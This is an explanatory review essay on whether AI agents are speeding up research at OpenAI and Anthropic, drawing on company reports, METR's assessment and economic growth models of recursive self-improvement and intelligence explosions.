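OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, mostly covers inputs and activity. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each person used about 25 agent-hours per working day, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock. Before June, total agent time was less than human working time.

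The figure measures how long agents work, so an agent that pursues a wrong idea for eight hours adds a full workday, while one that does a person's daily work in an hour adds only an eighth of a workday.

Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily agent use, valued at public prices, rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 worth a day. Emberson reports that coding-agent use at OpenAI has recently been doubling roughly every month.

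The evidence on activity is less dramatic. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown. Agents did more of every kind of research work, including technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of what they did. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The drop in attendance is limited evidence but fairly trustworthy, because researchers had no reason to stay away unless they were getting help elsewhere.

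OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its best-known result, that agents finished 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March, they had finished 23% without help.

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The same article mentions researchers who use up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day.

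OpenAI explained in September how it judges success. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or failure, and the company counts only tasks whose outcome it can establish. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would have taken. These choices probably favour the agents somewhat, since agents tend to do best on tasks with a clear outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise just because they have learned what agents are good at. It can also fall because they delegate more complex tasks, which OpenAI says is happening over time. The doubling since March is large enough that the agents have very probably improved.

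The time saved by a 46% success rate depends on how much time failed attempts waste. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to do the whole task if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, delegating reduces the average time only to 2.8 hours. At 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, making the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. Longer tasks also need more supervision. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

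### Tokens compared with experiments

To contrast inputs with activity, Naam says that token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments rose only 1.6-fold. Neither figure appears in the text of OpenAI's September report. The 124-fold figure fits the chart Willison describes, because $600 a day is 124 times about $5, and the line for February is close to zero. But a multiple of such a small starting value means little. If the median researcher had used $10 a day in February, the rise would have been only 60-fold, though researchers' habits would have changed almost as much.

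OpenAI's September figure for experiments is per *active experimenter*, not per researcher. If agents allow more people to run experiments, the company's total can rise faster than the average per experimenter.

OpenAI's report also contains evidence that GPUs are in short supply. In August, the company placed new security restrictions on its Astra models, and the GPU capacity used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If researchers fill spare GPUs that quickly, they must already have more experiments waiting than the company can run, so better agents can't add many to the number it runs.

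Naam's comparison is therefore a good argument against judging research by token use. OpenAI similarly warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. But the 1.6-fold increase in experiments isn't an upper limit on how much agents have helped.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from outcomes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR couldn't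 freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The AP report omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because agents do much worse on open-ended work.

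The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that results from the public models alone could also mean that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's earlier analysis put that model 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, was back on the old trend. With so little data, one large jump can raise the measured growth rate as much as a lasting change of pace. Only results from later models can show which happened, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

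The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the index could understate its progress. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up by adopting methods that other companies already used, which would speed up Anthropic but not the field.

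METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right and Anthropic's current pace is 1.9 times its old one, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Applying the same 80% to the estimate for all developers gives a speedup from AI of 1.3 times.

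Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute. Naam, who praises OpenAI for its openness, calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

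The timing makes the 80% harder to accept without more evidence. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic likewise attributed the advances it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. METR's conclusion therefore requires AI to have become the main cause within months. That is possible, since agents improved quickly in 2026, but a major human discovery could also have kept producing gains for a year.

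### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the increase in productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. If each previously contributed half of the progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for some uncertainty.

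Progress in methods depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Here, a tenfold increase means that every researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, which is worth far more than hiring nine extra people for each one.

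Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But there are good reasons to distrust such reports. After Anthropic published an earlier staff estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the size and framing of a staff survey and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

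Kwa's model gives a smaller effect. If eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, Cotra's square-root rule implies that methods improve 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress is then 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, depending on whether methods contributed half or two thirds of it. This is close to METR's estimate for all developers and well below 1.9. The code figures are older than METR's assessment, so several months of improvement in agents could explain the gap. Otherwise, AI must help Anthropic's researchers with much more than writing code, or causes other than AI must explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

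### Anthropic's changing statements

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

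The public statement was literally consistent with that figure, but it gave readers the wrong impression, because nobody can measure research closely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even METR's later estimate, made with better data, has a confidence interval that extends well above and below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

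In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met it. The company said it based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Cotra had reached the same conclusion four days earlier, but on the grounds that METR's results seemed to show that the pace of progress had already doubled. Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm this, because its policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. The company could meet its threshold while doubting that current models had doubled its pace. The change since August also doesn't prove that research sped up sharply in those three months, since an estimate just below 2 in August needed only a small change, or a more cautious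 interpretation, to cross the threshold.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a record of how well its successive models predict company code they haven't seen. From this record, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the models' prediction error, or loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

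This measurement has two advantages over a benchmark index. Loss is continuous, so it stays informative even when models answer nearly every question correctly. It also measures pretraining directly, whereas a benchmark score can rise because a company trained its model on similar tasks.

Growth in computing power doesn't easily explain the change. Under a simple scaling law, the loss falls by about the same percentage every time computing power increases tenfold. If the computing power for pretraining had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast by itself. But if it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, a sixfold yearly increase would be enough. Ruling out computing power therefore requires knowing how fast OpenAI's pretraining runs had been growing before 2026.

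A sevenfold change in the loss also does not mean that research became seven times as fast. A single improvement in the training data or the network's design could lower the loss abruptly and then have no further effect. Newer models' predictions would also improve more on this test than on other text if the models had learned from more code in OpenAI's style, or if AI wrote some of the test code.

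The loss also doesn't indicate whether people or AI made the discoveries behind it. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. If the company expects the avalanche in the future, AI may not have been the main cause of the 2026 improvement.

### Whether other measures show the same change

If research at the leading companies has sped up, benchmark scores should be improving faster, and on some benchmarks they are. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months. Epoch's fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch thinks the trend may have stayed steady because companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement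 learning on such restricted conditions. A change would also have been hard to detect, because the data covered only about a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The WeirdML result is some evidence against a broad acceleration, because general improvements in pretraining should also improve performance on WeirdML. It fits better with faster progress on the kinds of tasks that companies train for.

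Revenue gives a rough indication of whether customers find the models more useful. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

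The same problem can affect any measure of the best models. If a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, the frontier starts to move at the faster company's pace, and the trend bends upwards even though neither company's rate of improvement has changed.

### Separating AI from other causes

Computing power and staff were already growing before 2026, so the earlier rate of progress includes the effects of that growth. Either could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

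| Measurement | Faster growth in computing power | Faster hiring | Catching up with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: experiments per active experimenter | Could explain it | Unlikely, since the figure is per person | Doesn't apply |
| Anthropic's index: 1.9 times | METR rules it out | Could explain part | Could explain part |
| Index with all developers: 1.4 times | Could explain part | Could explain part | Mostly ruled out |
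| OpenAI's pretraining loss: 7 times | Depends on earlier growth | Could explain part | Could explain part |
| METR's randomised pilot: 1.8 times | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

METR's assessment comes closest to isolating the effect of AI in a whole company. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and METR's staff had data on hiring and AI use that no other outsider has seen. But the 80% figure is a judgment about what would have happened without AI, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

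Only METR's pilot measures the effect of AI directly. It randomly gave people either an older or a newer Claude model, so the result leaves out whatever the older model already contributed. The pilot covered a single fine-tuning script, with an automatic score and no queue for GPUs, so the best causal evidence comes from a small part of research with unusually few complications.

A company could run a similar experiment on its real work. Whenever Anthropic or OpenAI has a new internal model, it could give a randomly chosen half of its research teams access a month early. If every team kept its usual share of GPUs, the company could compare how many of each group's improvements survived testing in a large model. A month might be too short to detect a modest difference, but repeating the experiment with each new model would gradually provide enough data to detect one. Teams would still learn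 from each other, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of early access.

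## Whether automated research would speed itself up

METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That doubling could be a one-off gain, like that from buying faster computers, or the start of a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion doesn't follow if new ideas become hard enough to find, or if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

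### The argument in five premises

The usual modern version of Good's argument holds the number of chips fixed and asks whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Software here includes algorithms, training data and harnesses. The argument has five premises:

1. Agents can do all the research that people now do.
2. Better software yields more agents, or better ones, on the same chips.
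3. More research effort still makes progress faster.
4. The extra effort outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
5. The gains carry over from AI research to general ability.

Without the last premise, the result might be AI that is superb at AI research and ordinary at everything else.

Some of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observe in a note published by METR (2026) that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Weak feedback already exists, so the remaining dispute is about how strong it can get.

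### The growth model

Most attempts to settle the dispute adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = k × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, measured by how many equally capable agents it can run on a given set of chips. E is research effort, k is a constant, and dA/dt is the rate at which the software improves. The parallel exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the rate of progress. The difficulty exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves by the time the software is four times as good.

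Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × E^λ × A^(−β). While people do the research, E doesn't depend on A, so growth slows unless companies keep hiring. Once agents do all of it, software that is ten times as good runs ten times as many agents, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

The table shows what happens after a tenfold improvement in software if λ is 0.5.

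| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ten times the effort | 3.16x | 3.16x |
| Effect of harder ideas | 0.40x | 0.20x |
| Growth rate compared with before | 1.26x | 0.63x |
| Time for ten tenfold improvements in a row, if the first takes a year | 4.4 years | 169 years |

With β at 0.4, each tenfold improvement takes about 79% as long as the one before. If this pattern continued indefinitely, software in the model would become infinitely good in slightly less than five years. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a reason that the standard model leaves out. Each round of the feedback loop requires designing, training and deploying a new system, and the time this takes is called the generation time. Infinite progress by a fixed date would require infinitely many rounds, which is impossible if a round can't get shorter than,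 say, a week. Growth could still stay faster than exponential for a long time, because each round could multiply quality by more than the last.

Experiments on small teams of agents suggest a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7, but the λ of a whole field could differ. A field can spread its researchers over thousands of problems, while the members of a team work on one problem and soon get in each other's way. But rival laboratories often make the same discovery separately, and in Chai's simulation λ fell as the swarm grew. β is even harder to measure in an experiment, because it describes how difficulty rises over years of progress.

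### Forethought's case for an explosion

Forecasters can avoid this problem by using historical growth rates. If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort equals λ/β, so neither exponent has to be measured separately. This ratio, which forecasters call r, is the number of times software quality has doubled for each doubling of research effort. Automated research accelerates if r is greater than 1.

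In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in a report for the research organisation Forethought and argued that an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated the size of such an explosion. They started from computer vision, where Epoch AI had found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and made a series of adjustments.

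| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models possible | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware would no longer bring new easy ideas within reach | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

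The argument depends on the two upward adjustments. Without them, the downward adjustments would leave r at about 0.4. The larger one doubles r, and it is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, neither of which closely resembles a company full of agents. Davidson and Houlden give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that software progress would accelerate at about 60%. That percentage follows from the range, since about 60% of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use.

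One version of the growth model also accounts for the need to run experiments. It defines research effort as labour^α × compute^(1−α), with α set at 0.5. With the chips fixed, ten times as many agents produce only 3.2 times as much effort, so growth accelerates only if αλ is greater than β. The median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so αλ is 0.30, only just above β. After a tenfold improvement in software, growth would be 1.12 times as fast.

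To simulate an explosion, Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this alone would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Software could then improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

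In the median case, feedback contributes little. After the initial jump, progress speeds up by only about another 16% before it starts to slow, because in the model, r falls as software approaches its limits. Three years of AI progress would take about ten months. This means six years of software progress, since Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of past progress. If software progress stayed eight times as fast throughout, those six years would take nine months.

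Most of the gain in the median case comes from adding a huge workforce all at once. Feedback matters more in the extreme simulations, where r is well above 1 and the limits are far away. A real company, however, would automate its research gradually, and earlier agents would already have found some of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the initial speed-up builds over five years, and their main conclusion held.

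### When agents can do only part of the work

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and it isn't inevitable that it ever will. In open-ended tests, agents have handled the engineering well but often failed to rescue a project whose first ideas didn't work. Any work left to people would limit how much faster research could become.

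Agents may also improve some parts of a model's training but not others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from code that a program can test in minutes, and the other half depends on design choices that take weeks to test. Even if agents made the easily tested part almost free, the total cost would fall by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts to help with the other part too. Some improvements are also limited by hardware. Code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can only become twice as fast.

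Another difficulty is that better software may not yield more or better agents on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some improvements apparently help only when a company also uses more computing power. If most are like that, agents with a fixed number of chips could invent excellent algorithms but be unable to benefit from them.

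The history may be misleading, though, because companies were building larger models every year, which gave researchers good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Agents with a fixed number of chips would have as good a reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

The best-known objection is that agents need GPUs to test their ideas, so a million agents with no more GPUs than before might spend most of their time waiting. OpenAI's researchers already seem to have more experiments waiting than the company can run.

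How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Enough labour can make up for scarce computing power if σ is above 1, but the scarce input sets a limit if σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power start out equally important, even infinitely many agents would only double research effort.

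| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume | αλ is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is less than zero, so new ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is hard to believe, since it would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ at 2.58, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages took up a shrinking share of research spending. This suggests that computing power and labour can replace each other.

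They then measured computing power by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. The largest models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests they had no good substitute for these experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

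The same data can support an intelligence explosion or rule one out, depending on how researchers count experiments. The data are also poor. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption weakens the lower estimate most, because it means the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run stayed constant for a decade.

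One good reply to the objection that computing power would limit the speedup is that agents could use it better, by designing experiments more carefully, testing more ideas at small scale and catching bugs before a run starts. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. On that estimate, halving their computing power would slow them by about 14%. But these researchers were imagining a modest change to their own jobs, so their estimate may be a poor guide to a company where agents outnumber GPUs.

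The other reply is that software has improved even though, as Davidson and Houlden point out, companies haven't been able to run more frontier-sized experiments. Computing power grew, but so did frontier models. However, companies could run more medium-sized experiments during those years, and that growth would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

An experiment would be more informative than further analysis of company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Using agents for the labour would make this much cheaper. In practice, the number of chips won't stay fixed, because better models attract revenue and investment that pay for more chips. But building data centres takes longer than editing code, so this feedback would be slower than feedback through software alone.

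### A ceiling on parallel work

Even with unlimited chips, there might be a limit to how many agents can do useful work in parallel. The standard model has no such limit. In it, a λ below 1 means that each extra agent adds less than the last, but enough agents can still raise progress to any speed.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that adding researchers could speed up research without limit. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore introduces a quantity called parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, running the parts at once and recombining the results.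 Effective research effort is the smaller of the total effort available and the amount these tools can put to use.

Better tools raise this ceiling, so the outcome depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the table illustrates using the growth model above, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, once the number of agents has reached the ceiling.

| Rise in the ceiling when software becomes ten times as good | Growth rate compared with before | Outcome |
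|---|---|---|
| Tenfold or more | 1.26x | The usual explosion |
| Eightfold | 1.13x | A slower explosion |
| 6.3-fold | 1x | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling rises even more slowly, growth slows down. Even with steady growth, automation might make research much faster, but research wouldn't keep accelerating.

AI research can only go so fast, partly because some experiments have to wait for others. This limited even the largest swarms of agents in Chai's simulation. Faster chips or shorter experiments would raise that limit, but more agents would not. The agents also have to find different things to try.

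A new agent can start with everything its predecessors knew and read their logs, without the months of training a person needs, so switching from people to agents could raise the ceiling a great deal. Trammell argues that this would be a one-time jump, after which the number of agents could again grow faster than anyone's ability to organise them. The ceiling also applies only to the number of agents at work. Individual agents could still develop better research taste, and developers might learn to make them think less alike.

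Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence can't establish when. Researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling on what more agents can achieve in a fixed time rises. They could measure this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on a problem such as the nanoGPT speedrun, then repeating the test with better coordination tools.

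### How strong the feedback is now

The premise that extra effort outruns the growing difficulty of finding ideas is about the future, but researchers can ask how close the feedback already comes to sustaining itself. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads, through better agents and more research, to a further improvement of s%. That leads to another s²%, and so on. If s is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and the total approaches 1/(1 − s) times the original improvement. If s is 1 or more, the gains never shrink.

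This is why the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't settle the argument. With s at 0.5, feedback eventually doubles every improvement from other sources, such as human ideas, but progress still depends on those sources.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the feedback in three steps:

1. Research effort and software quality have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% better software.
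2. A 1% improvement in software raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
3. Each extra point on the index makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

For the feedback to sustain itself, each one-point rise in a model's score has to raise researchers' productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period. By the end, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to 9% per point, so s is a little under 0.6. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain.

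Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He concludes that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, so s is between 0.1 and 0.2 and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to other improvements. His chart of the loop's strength cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, and with the other values they use, his conclusion would mean that AI made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Kwa's estimate from code output, about 2.8 times, lies between the two and gives an s of about 0.4.

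Naam also argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. Past progress relied on companies adding researchers and chips every year. If that growth slows, AI has to make up for the shortfall before it can speed up progress.

All these estimates are below 1, but modest changes to the assumptions would raise some of them above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, covering every stage of training, that software improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the percentage needed per point would fall from 15 to about 7, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

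An average over 16 points of the index also hides any recent strengthening of the feedback. The early models were of little use to researchers, so most of the productivity gain probably came in the last few points. If the productivity of Anthropic's researchers rose from four times its old level to the ten times that Cotra estimates within six points, the feedback has passed the threshold. But Cotra's figure depends on METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration.

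Naam's case is therefore better evidence about the period up to mid-2026 than about what comes next. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Cunningham and Whitfill calculate that the feedback is below the threshold, but write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The blogger Noah Smith is agnostic and wonders how much the question matters in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion.

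### Whether the gains carry over to general ability

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if the feedback does become strong enough, the result won't be AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks agents confined to a data centre could raise their benchmark scores for years without getting much better at work outside it.

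Reed mainly argues that models become good at what they can practise. They learn programming from text that is itself the work, but the text available for most other jobs only describes the work. Books about presidents, for example, don't record the steps of becoming one. Claude writes fluent advice on the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

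There are several ways in which automated researchers might get around the missing practice, and Reed has an answer to each:

- They could invent methods that learn from much less data. Reed replies that this doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
- They could simulate the missing experience. Reed doubts that they could tell a good simulation from a bad one. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that AI graders accept. And some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people make their choices.
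- They could build models that learn on the job, as people do. Reed replies that they couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

Reed's reply about learning on the job is the least convincing. Developers can test a learning method on games and subjects that a model has never seen, and the newest models have started to improve substantially with practice at a complex board game. A method that worked on many unfamiliar tasks would have a fair chance of working in an office. Cunningham and colleagues likewise suggest that a system built only to optimise benchmarks might find a much more efficient way of learning, which would quickly lead to broader progress.

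The claim about practice has better evidence, because the recent acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. MLExpert's practice on Kaggle contests did help with other tasks, but those tasks were similar to the contests.

Even if Reed is right, AI research could still accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs, and AI research needs only the narrow ones to speed itself up. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics and discover new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier work stayed slow. Reed expects the broader abilities to arrive too, but only as fast as companies can put AI to work and collect data from it. AI companies already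 have many customers, so that process has begun.

Reed's argument may also apply to AI research. If research taste comes from practice with slow feedback, agents that practised only on benchmarks might never acquire it. Each generation could then score higher on benchmarks without getting better at designing its successor.

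## Forecasts of when research is automated and how fast progress then runs

Forecasts of when research will be automated depend on what counts as automation. An assistant that runs experiments on request and an AI that outperforms every human expert could arrive years apart, so two forecasters may give different dates mainly because they use different definitions.

### The milestones

In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the intern goal.

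An intern works on questions that someone else has chosen. That description fits OpenAI's own data, in which agents do more and more of every kind of research work but very little of the high-level planning. The declaration adds little evidence beyond those data, because OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group defines milestones by what a company would rather give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses this approach for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extends it to research and adds a milestone for nearly everything else.

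| Milestone | Whose term | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | AI helps researchers about as much as an intern would |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | AI delivers larger research projects on its own |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
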